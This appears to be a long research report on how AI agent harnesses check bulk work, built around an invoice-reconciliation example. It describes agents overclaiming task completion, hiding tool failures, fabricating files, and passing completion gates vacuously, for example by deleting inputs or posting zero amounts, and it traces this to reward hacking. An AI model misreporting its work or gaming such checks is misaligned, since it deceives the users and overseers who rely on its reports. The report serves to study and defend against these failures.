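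The 22.7% is the share of runs that the harness ended because a tag was missing, not the rate of false claims. Two models accounted for 110 of those 131 runs. False completion claims ended only 1.6% of runs, so a gate against them would have rescued few of these tasks. The study is better evidence against making a run depend on the model's tags than for the effectiveness of completion gates. It did not test a batch of 480 invoices, which would give an agent many more opportunities to stop early than a two-step task.

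### Work with no list to start from

A harness needs a list to compare the work with, and some tasks start without one, such as a search for every court ruling that cites a certain statute. Wang and colleagues limit their advice to cases "where independent task state exists".

The harness can still build a list during the run, because all search results pass through it. It adds each ruling that a search returns, and the gate stays closed until the agent has summarised every ruling or given a reason for excluding it. The agent can add entries but can't delete them. If one scanned PDF turns out to hold three invoices, the agent marks the scan as split and adds three entries that refer back to it.

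This catches rulings the agent found and then forgot, but not rulings that no search returned. If the agent stops searching too soon, its list will be short, but every entry will still have an outcome. The harness can require it to run certain queries and open every page of results, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether those queries are enough. A request such as "tidy up this folder" is even harder to check because it doesn't define what an item is. Fixed code can confirm that no file has disappeared, but not that the folder is tidy.

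### Exclusions that need judgement

A check that required a posting for every file would push the agent to post a supplier's statement as if it were an invoice. The usual solution is for the check to also accept files the agent has excluded with a reason, as the pseudocode does with rejections, and to let someone else judge whether the reason is good.

Li and colleagues make a similar distinction in SpecHarness. A requirement is binding only if it is mandatory, its details come from the task materials, and it can be verified by a check that proved reliable in development. Ambiguous or subjective requirements remain advice to the agent. In the invoice job, the gate would check that every rejection has a reason, but not whether an invoice was too blurred to read.

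This lets the agent skip work, since it could reject 200 invoices as unreadable and the run would still count as complete. The harness can at least detect that 200 rejections is far more than the usual handful and hold the run for a person to review.

The harness can also have a second model assess the reasons. *Bounded Loops* shows how to do this without weakening the gate, by accepting work only if both the fixed check and the model approve it. The model can then reject good work by mistake, but it can't let through anything the fixed check would have stopped.

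### Gates that stop good runs

A faulty gate can block finished work. Li and colleagues measured this by counting how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's successful runs still succeeded when SpecHarness was in control. The full system preserved 60 of 62 (96.8%). When they let it enforce checks that had not passed its reliability test, it preserved 56 of 62 (90.3%), and the overall pass rate fell from 85.1% to 79.3%. This version also accepted slightly fewer bad runs, so it would have seemed better to someone who looked only at wrongly accepted work.

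Formatting can cause the same problem. A harness with the strict parser that Wang and colleagues used would have rejected all of Astra's stage tags, even the correct ones, because of the wrapper. In the invoice job, a dropped leading zero would have a similar effect, and the harness could send the agent back to post the same invoice up to twice more.

A gate also has to distinguish bad work from a failure of the check itself. *Bounded Loops* uses three verdicts: pass, reject and unable to tell. The last applies only when someone has called the check incorrectly or one of its own files is missing or unreadable. If the agent leaves a required file empty, the verdict is reject. An invoice harness needs a similar distinction. If the accounting system is down and the harness treats the failed query as an empty result, it will count all 480 invoices as missing and restart the batch.

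### Passing the gate without doing the work

The pseudocode above has a serious flaw. If the inbox folder is empty or the harness reads the wrong folder, `manifest` is empty, so the three lists of problems are empty too, and the run ends as complete even though the agent has opened no invoices. *Bounded Loops* calls this vacuity, meaning that a check passes because the thing it should examine is absent. An agent with write access to the folder could cause the same result by deleting files before the harness lists them. The harness can guard against this by refusing an empty manifest and comparing the manifest's length with a count from another source, such as the mail server that received the invoices.

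It can be hard to see that a more elaborate check is vacuous. One gate in *Bounded Loops* was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from its own list of known sources. An invented case from a law reporter that wasn't on the list didn't match the pattern, so the gate never examined it. The paper also describes self-attestation, in which a check applies a strict test to a value supplied by the party being checked. A gate that requires 480 lines marked "done" is self-attesting if the agent writes those lines.

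The researchers found 47 faulty gates in their own catalogue, in code that had already passed review and shipped. After they repaired the gates, none accepted any of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. When they introduced new kinds of damage without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3% of the newly damaged work. The figure applies only to those gates, but it shows how misleading it can be to test a gate only against faults its developers have already repaired.

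Retries add to this risk, because each one gives bad work another chance to pass. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of bad attempts and the errors are independent, an agent that submits bad work three times has a 14% chance of getting it accepted. Comparing invoice numbers is unlikely to produce random errors like these, but an agent could pass the comparison by posting every invoice with an amount of zero. The harness would have to compare amounts too to catch that.

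## The case for leaving the check with the user, and whether users can read a mismatch

A harness compares only what someone has told it to compare. If two suppliers send their invoices by post and nobody scans them, those invoices never reach the inbox folder. The harness will still match all 480 numbers and mark the run complete. The clerk who delegated the job may know about those suppliers, or may remember that the company usually gets about 500 invoices a month.

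### What the user knows

Users can also decide what counts as finished, sometimes only after seeing the result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. One participant noticed that the agent had returned only five of the six but decided that five was "probably good enough". A completion gate would have rejected the list because one was missing. Other participants changed their request once they saw what was available. Similarly, a clerk may decide that a disputed bill can wait until next month, which neither the agent nor the harness has the authority to do.

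The user often has a total from somewhere else, such as a supplier's statement or the post room's count. That total can show that items are missing from the manifest, which checking the work against the manifest cannot. But outside figures go out of date. *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right* describes resuming a project whose notes listed 14 repositories still to convert. A two-minute check showed that other work had since emptied some of them and that several new ones had appeared. The total might still have looked about right, because the new repositories offset some of the emptied ones.

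The same blogger ran eight agents in parallel, each converting one repository. All eight accurately reported success, but none had updated the project's shared tracking document, because each assumed the others might be editing it. Someone noticed the gap only by reading the eight reports together. A harness could also have caught it, but only if someone had thought to require the update.

Users also have the strongest reason to check. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who delegates a task defines it, grants the agent its authority and bears the consequences. If five suppliers go unpaid, they will call the clerk. One participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through AI results line by line because "I'm accountable for it".

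In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students delegated five everyday tasks to an agent called OpenClaw. They were often willing to tolerate imperfect output, but not unauthorised actions that were irreversible or visible to others. Posting an invoice can be such an action if it triggers a payment, which is a reason to ask the user before an agent repairs a mismatch.

### A gap of seven that hides five

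Suppose the clerk comes back to the message "473 of 480 posted". The obvious next step is to look for the other seven invoices. The accounting system shows seven rejections, each with a reason, so the clerk concludes that the batch is complete. But the 473 postings include five duplicates, and five invoices have no record at all. The clerk has correctly explained the gap of seven but missed all five omitted invoices, and studying the rejections more carefully wouldn't have revealed them.

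The size of the gap depends on which figure the message gives. All four of these figures are true of the same batch:

| Figure in the message | Gap from 480 | What lies behind the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 480 records in the system | 0 | Five duplicates cancel out five omissions |
| 473 postings | 7 | Seven rejections, with the omissions still hidden |
| 468 different invoices posted | 12 | Seven rejections and five omissions |
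| 475 different invoices posted or rejected | 5 | Five omissions |

Only the last figure counts the omissions separately. The third combines them with the rejections, so a clerk looking for the 12 invoices can quickly find the seven that were rejected but still needs a list of invoice numbers to find the other five.

A total in money can reveal the problem without locating it. If the missing invoices come to €6,200 and the duplicated ones to €4,950, the records in the system will total €1,250 less than the invoices in the folder. The clerk might then search for a single invoice of €1,250, which doesn't exist. A practical guide by Libnanews uses an invented table of contributions to an association to warn that a correct sum can hide a deleted formula. It recommends comparing identifiers before and after the job rather than trusting a statement such as "no lines deleted".

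### Reports that users challenged

Users sometimes catch a wrong count. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. When the user questioned the jump, the agent checked the folder again, found six old files and four new ones, and changed the total to ten in the project's status file. The correction went into a pull request, and the user later downloaded the updated version.

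The agent had created the right files but miscounted them. The user probably noticed because they knew the starting figure and the total was more than double it. A false total of 11 would have been easier to miss, as would a shortfall of five in 480, which is only about 1%.

The argument for leaving the check with the user comes from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents working on public code. Tang and colleagues had earlier labelled 1,221 passages in these conversations as inaccurate self-reporting. From these, Yang and colleagues kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared the claims with the agents' records and could classify 339 of them, from 258 cases.

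| Type of claim | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although two controls on the page still had the old text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | "All clean", based on a line that showed only that a code check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed missing output on a test mode that does produce it |
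| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as healthy, using a result for the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. Yang and colleagues divided the four types into 11 subtypes. The largest was overstated completeness, with 110 claims (32.4%). In these, the agent claimed to have covered a whole collection or implementation when at least one required part was unfinished, much like an agent that reports all 480 invoices as processed when some were not. Another subtype was false claims about which actions the agent had taken. One agent reported "7 locations updated" after adding a tooltip to an app, but in one of the seven it had imported the code without displaying the tooltip.

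Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.29 further user turns, with a median of three, and about one case in ten took nine or more. The recorded time averaged 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57. It includes the agent's responses and tool calls but not the time between an agent's message and the user's next one, so it doesn't measure how long users spent on the problem. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, although failing software may account for some of the difference.

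All of these follow-up figures come from claims that a user caught and an agent conceded, so they can't be used to estimate how many false claims users missed. To estimate how common false claims were, Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports from a separate random sample of sessions with the agents' records, whether or not anyone had objected. They found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support, in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports had more than one. They didn't measure how many of these claims users had noticed, and many of the claims had nothing to do with skipped items.

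Experienced users expect to miss some of the worst failures. Mittal and colleagues analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted the reported failures into 23 types. In one case, an agent claimed to have finished updating 15 files when it had left one out. They then had 73 experienced users read scenarios and rate five types each. Participants thought the more severe types were harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. Claiming an action that never happened was among the severe, hard-to-notice failures, while stopping before the task was done was among the less serious. Although the study didn't measure what people actually detect, these ratings suggest that an agent that openly stops at invoice 473 is a smaller problem for its user than one that claims to have finished.

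Software can help users find claims to question. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the agent's records. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. The two set-ups differed in several ways, but the result fits Fox and colleagues' finding that models do better with specific facts to check than with an open question about what is missing.

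A user could start from FaithDetector's flags instead of reading a log of several hundred tool calls. About one unfaithful claim in eight would still go unflagged, and some flags would waste the user's time. In one case, the agent claimed that an installation had created a file. The installation normally creates that file, but the detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

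### How people check finished work

In the first study of Magentic-UI, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a food order, but the cart contained only two. In the search for tuna appetizers, only one of ten completed attempts fully met the request. In most of the others, the agent had not scrolled through the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible on screen. Participants were handling three tasks at once, as people who delegate work often do.

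In a second study with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested other ways to present a finished run. Participants recognised 65% of wrong answers with a checklist of requirements and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

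In the third study, 12 new participants each judged some answers with the original log and others with an improved version with a checklist linked to the evidence. They judged 73% of answers correctly with the log and 77% with the checklist, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a group. With the checklist, they correctly identified wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the log.

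The checklist may have caused some of this misplaced confidence. The researchers had filled it in from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. A mismatch report based on the agent's progress file would have the same flaw. One participant doubted that the agent's search was complete but could not verify this: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

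A larger experiment suggests that users can stop scrutinizing an agent's work too early when a check passes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they left unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

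Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these the extra step was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, though in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. One program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a member's bill. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should have been zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not have.

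Adding the 473 postings to the 7 rejections is a similarly generic check, since the total is 480 whether or not some postings are duplicates. Sorting the postings by invoice number would expose the duplicates, but the clerk might still mistake a duplicate for a correction.

Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second half. By then they had seen the results of their first three tasks, but they had also had more practice, and the study can't separate the two effects. Participants with more programming skill caught more defects. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did, which suggests that knowing accounts would help the clerk more than experience with agents would.

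These defects were wrong results, which are easier to see than omissions. No participant in these user studies had to explain the difference between two conflicting counts for a large batch. So the prediction that a clerk would misread "473 of 480" is based on the arithmetic and on studies of other kinds of checking.

Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites research in which human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that reviewers may find omissions particularly hard to spot.

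Even a careful user can check in the wrong direction. The blogger whose agent deleted 474 files checked the work directly, counting the deletions in the project's version history, opening four of the files the agent had kept, and comparing eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes. Everything matched. But the eight rows came from the finished spreadsheet, and under the auditors' sampling rule such a sample can't reveal a note that the agent never transferred.

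### Warnings that users stop reading

The invoice job repeats every month, and a check that keeps finding nothing is easy to skip. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one said they examined an agent's work at first but stopped once it seemed reliable. Attention may have faded quickly in the experiment too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people saw the tasks in the second order, so the result is tentative.

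Requests for approval have a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust.

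Unlike an approval prompt, a mismatch report arrives once, after the work, and doesn't hold the agent up. But if it flags seven ordinary rejections every month, the clerk may learn to dismiss it, even in the month when five invoices are missing. Reading it also takes effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the workload of people reading code at every level of experience, because they had to both understand the code and compare the AI's output with their own understanding.

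### What a readable mismatch report contains

To act on a mismatch, a user needs to know which items it concerns, why each one is there, where the numbers come from and what to do next. A report on the invoice batch could begin with its sources. The manifest has 480 invoice numbers, which the harness listed from the inbox folder before the run. The accounting system, queried after the run, has a posting or rejection for 475 of them. The report would then list the exceptions:

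| Invoices | Record in the accounting system | Reason | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213–217 | None | After the connection dropped, the agent resumed at 218 (tool log) | Query again, then post |
| 208–212 | Two postings each | The agent resent them after the connection dropped (tool log) | Hold payment and reverse one posting of each |
| 41, 96, 130, 388 | Rejected | No purchase order number | Ask the buyer for the number |
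| 57, 301 | Rejected | Supplier not in the system | Add the supplier or confirm the rejection |
| 244 | Rejected | Unreadable scan | Request a new copy |

The omissions come first because a clerk who starts with the seven rejections may stop after explaining them. Listing duplicates and omissions in separate rows keeps them from cancelling out, as they do in the totals. The identifiers let the clerk open each invoice without searching for it. In one of Fox and colleagues' methods for checking clinical notes, each flag similarly identifies the missing fact.

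The reasons given for omissions need more caution. The tool log supports the explanation for invoices 213–217, but an agent without such evidence could still produce a plausible one. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies often accepted wrong answers because the process sounded reasonable. If no record explains an omission, the report should list the reason as unknown.

Each number needs a source and a time because records change. A colleague might post invoice 213 by hand while the clerk is reading the report, and an agent then working from the old list would create another duplicate. Libnanews similarly warns against restarting a half-finished file operation without rechecking the folder. Yang and colleagues recommend that a completion claim include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. Mittal and colleagues suggest adding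 evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots, so that users don't have to choose between trusting the agent's account and reading the whole log.

When an agent proposes an action, the user should be able to suggest a different one. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted this option when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting its suggestion. For invoice 57, the clerk might know that the supplier has changed its name and is already in the system. The report should also show which actions are hard to undo, since reversing a posting is usually easier than recovering a payment.

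Yang and colleagues present their recommendations as proposals that still need testing, and the Magentic-UI checklist shows that clearer presentation can raise confidence without improving accuracy. A report built from the accounting system at least avoids repeating the agent's false claims as green ticks. The manifest can still be wrong, so the user needs to know where the 480 came from. A clerk who sees that the list came from the inbox folder can add the invoices that the two other suppliers send by post.

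## How accurate agents are about what they covered

How much of the reconciliation an agent can do alone depends on how accurately it reports its own coverage. If the agent in the invoice job had ended with "I have no record of posting invoices 213–217", the clerk could have gone straight to those five, and a completion gate or a mismatch report would have added little. Smyth and colleagues tested this accuracy with OverclaimBench, a suite that compares the files coding agents opened with what the agents told the user about their review.

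### Five reviews with a known set of files

In each of the suite's five scenarios, the agent gets a folder of files to review and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in some of the files to measure what a partial review misses.

| Scenario | Files | What the brief covers | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 100 | The main risks in a billing service's code | 4 |
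| Infrastructure review | 100 | What to fix first in an infrastructure configuration | 1 |
| Release check | 221 | Whether a payments service is ready to ship | 4 |
| Proof review | 240 | Whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 3 |
| Sprint planning | 519 | What a software team has to do next, and the risks | 3 |

Eight commercial models ran in their vendors' own command-line tools: Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex for OpenAI's, Antigravity for Google's and Grok Build for xAI's. The results therefore reflect harnesses that customers use. Four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Every task was possible, and all the files for any one scenario fit together in each commercial model's context. The prompt asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review, so an agent that skipped files had an obvious place to say so.

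Fixed code determined which files each agent had touched. It found the lines that appeared in only one file, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. A file counted as touched if at least one of these lines appeared in a tool's output, whether the agent or a subagent had opened the file, searched it or printed it with a bulk command. Seeing only the file's name in a listing didn't count.

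A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the reports from runs that had left files untouched. It saw the final message, any saved report and the lists of touched and untouched files, but not the log of tool calls. Three runs illustrate its categories:

- Claude Sonnet 5 claimed full coverage, reporting that it had read all 240 proof files in full. It had opened one.
- GPT-5.6 Terra left a gap undisclosed. It wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.
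- Claude Opus 5 admitted a gap. It reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread proofs as the main hole in its account.

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falls into either of the first two categories, because a user could easily mistake it for the report of a complete review.

### What the agents claimed

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% claimed full coverage and 27.5% did not mention the gap. The rest admitted it. The table shows seven of the twelve models, including those with the highest and lowest value in each column.

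| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: claimed full coverage | Incomplete runs: gap undisclosed | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
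| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini, which refused the three code scenarios on security grounds and so had 40.

Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention what it had skipped. Opus 5 always described its coverage, and when its review was incomplete, that description was wrong more often than right. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so a user can't tell from the claim how much the agent missed.

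Claims of full coverage were unreliable in these runs. Even if all 366 complete runs had claimed full coverage, 409 of the resulting 775 claims (53%) would have been false. An admission that names the unread files is more useful because it tells the user where to look, but only about one in five incomplete runs included any admission.

A model assigned these categories by reading the reports, so Smyth and colleagues checked its consistency by having it classify every incomplete run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, which shows that the model was consistent but not that it was accurate. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report claimed full coverage or failed to mention the gap, so the overall 80.4% is more stable than its split between those two categories.

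### Reviews that agents share with subagents

If one agent becomes less thorough over a long list, an obvious remedy is to divide the list among several. Smyth and colleagues tested this with another 1,200 reviews, using three Claude and three GPT models. They instructed the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents in half the runs, and to do everything itself in the other half.

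| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that touched every file | 258 of 600 (43.0%) | 405 of 600 (67.5%) |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports among incomplete runs | 276 of 342 (80.7%) | 183 of 195 (93.8%) |

Delegation to subagents improved the reviews and reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent almost never disclosed it, and admissions fell from 66 to 12. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose mainly because of the Claude models, since the GPT models were already above 93% without subagents. The shares with and without subagents also describe different sets of runs. Delegation may have completed the reviews in which an agent working alone would have admitted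 a gap, and Opus 5 had only six incomplete runs left with subagents.

One possible explanation is that an agent directing other agents can pass their claims on to users without verifying them. Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Claude Opus 5 can do this, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its testing before release. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, compared a draft of the card with internal discussions and flagged that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to analyse such settings in future, but the card gives no figure for how often Opus 5 passes on unverified claims.

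A parent agent might split 480 invoices evenly among four subagents, one of which returns "all done" after processing 115 of its 120. If the parent adds up the four messages without checking the invoice numbers itself, it will report that all 480 were processed.

### Defects the reviews missed

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was partial. These admissions were also more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to detect. The other percentages also mix scenarios, so skipped files may not explain the whole difference between 58.2% and 32.4%.

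An agent can also misreport work on a file it has opened. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, certified the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. OverclaimBench doesn't count such cases as overclaims, because the agent opened the file. In the invoice job, an agent might similarly open an invoice with an unusual total and post the amount it expected.

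### How far the benchmark's results extend

The 67.9% comes from scenarios that Smyth and colleagues designed to demand thorough review, so it doesn't estimate how often agents skip items in general. They used large folders and spread defects across several files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. There are only five scenarios, and repeating each one 20 times doesn't add variety. The researchers also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it, although Opus 5 still had the lowest rate of misleading reports.

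OverclaimBench's most important limit for bulk work is that all five of its tasks involve reading. An agent can open only ten files and still write a one-page brief that looks complete. An agent that posts invoices has to produce a record for each one, which may make skipping less common, but OverclaimBench doesn't test this. Its tasks also gave agents a legitimate reason to be selective, because a good reviewer may search a large codebase for likely problems instead of reading all of it. Skipping files was therefore less serious than concealing it in the reports.

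Newer models may also make different errors. GPT-6 Astra, which the benchmark did not include, tended to underreport progress in the stage-report study by Wang and colleagues.

### Failures an agent can see and failures it can't

An experiment with browser tasks produced a similar pattern. A developer working alone ran a browser agent 160 times, on four tasks with two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. After each run, code checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set in advance and never shown to the agent. The agent never reported failure. The page met the condition in 64 runs. In 91 others, the agent reported success although the page did not meet the condition, and in the remaining five it ran out of steps without reaching a conclusion.

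Accuracy depended more on the task than on the model. Both models logged in to a website correctly in all 40 attempts. On a task that required keeping count of elements on a page, they failed 38 of 40 times and reported success each time. Some failures may have occurred because the agents misunderstood a condition they could not see. Nobody else has repeated the experiment.

When the developer then cut off the login session halfway through, which returned the agent to the login page, Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. The difference suggests that agents report obvious failures more reliably than subtle ones. In the invoice job, the dropped connection would produce an error message, but resuming five lines too far down the list would not.

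An agent may not report an error even when it can see it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* used 200 tasks in which something blocked the agent, such as a broken file reader or a document that didn't exist online. The researchers counted a run as deceptive when the final report implied success but the record showed failure, without judging intent. When the file reader was broken, the eleven models failed to mention it in 62.5% of runs on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the agent had to download a document that didn't exist, it hid the failure in 60.7% of runs, and in 45.0% it wrote a fake document and saved it as the download. The researchers counted an agent as honest if the fake contained any hint that it was synthetic, so the true number of invented files was higher.

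These models date from 2025 or earlier. Two follow-up tests on three of them changed the prompts. Many of the original prompts required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, and removing that requirement reduced hidden failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Telling the agent not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced them by 33.3 to 47.5 points, but the rates were still 25% to 50%. If an invoice harness accepts only "posted" or "rejected" for each item, the agent may choose one even for a file it couldn't open. A third status for items it couldn't process would let it report them accurately.

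### Complaints from real coding sessions

Benchmarks can exaggerate a problem by selecting tasks that provoke it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own projects. It defined misalignment as a breakdown made visible by the developer's objection or correction. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

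Agents misreported their work in 22.58% of the breakdowns (not of all sessions). This was the third most common problem, after violations of explicit constraints (38.33%) and misunderstandings of what the developer wanted (26.95%). Typically, an agent said that a feature worked or that an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this wasn't true. In about a quarter of the misreporting cases, the agent had also broken one of the developer's constraints and reported it as met.

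Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per user message fell, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of breakdowns. That share may have grown only because other problems declined faster. It also rose within code editors and within command-line tools, but neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

In 91.49% of the 1,504 breakdowns of all kinds that ended in a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. It corrected itself in 2.99%. The low rate of self-correction is partly due to the definition of a breakdown, which usually leaves out mistakes that the agent noticed before the developer did. It also leaves out omissions that nobody noticed. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37.24% for work reports with an unfaithful claim doesn't have this gap, because it doesn't depend on a user's objection.

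### What developers report about their own models

AI companies now test for this behaviour themselves. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic scores its models on "false completion claims", which are claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. An investigator model put each Claude model through about 3,200 simulated sessions, and another model scored the transcripts. Opus 5 misled users about as often as recent Claude models or less often, and it was much better at disclosing important facts and its own careless work. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so they don't show what share of completion claims a user should believe.

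According to the card, however, automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes found cases where the model had invented program output, file contents or citations for work it hadn't done. It had also blamed visible defects on the environment and declared the task finished. External users who tried early versions complained that the model sometimes did less than they had asked.

Anthropic's monitoring of internal use flagged fewer than 0.01% of responses as seriously misleading about how the model had reached a result. That is far below the rates in OverclaimBench, but the monitoring covered all kinds of responses and counted only cases above a certain severity. OverclaimBench's 80.4% applies only to long reviews that the agent had already left incomplete.

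OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work, according to Smyth and colleagues. Newer models don't always improve on every kind of honesty. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often obeyed system prompts that told it to state low-harm falsehoods. That finding doesn't cover false reports of finished work.

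### Why training might produce false reports

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false claim of full coverage may score as well as a true one, and an honest admission of incomplete coverage may score worse. Smyth and colleagues consider this a possible case of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without achieving what the measure was meant to reward.

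The strongest support comes from OpenAI's account of its o3 model, which Smyth and colleagues cite. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. As the developer, OpenAI could inspect the training, but its account covers only one older model. Studies of human feedback support the mechanism indirectly, because they found that training on people's ratings can make models more persuasive without a matching gain in correctness.

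OpenAI responded by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The results suggest that this training doesn't transfer well. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, GPT-5 never hid the failure when a document didn't exist, but hid it in 62.5% of runs when the file reader was broken. The later GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Those reviews were tedious but possible, and a model that had learned to admit when a task can't be done might not admit when it hasn't finished one.

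Pressure in a prompt can have a similar effect. On all three types of task in *DecepEval* (2026), agents gave deceptive reports more often when the prompt pushed them to deliver than under neutral conditions. In one case, the prompt warned that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty. The agent recognised that the code was still defective but overstated how much it had completed. This shows that incentives can influence reports, but not that training incentives caused the overclaims in OverclaimBench, where the prompts applied no pressure.

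Users rarely describe failures as gaming. Of 6,623 failures reported on Reddit, Mittal and colleagues put only 127 (1.9%) in the category for agents that appear to succeed without meeting the user's goal. In one of these, a company measured how fast its agent resolved support tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that they were. But the low figure is weak evidence against the explanation, because users can't see how a company trained a model, and other categories in the taxonomy cover false claims about actions.

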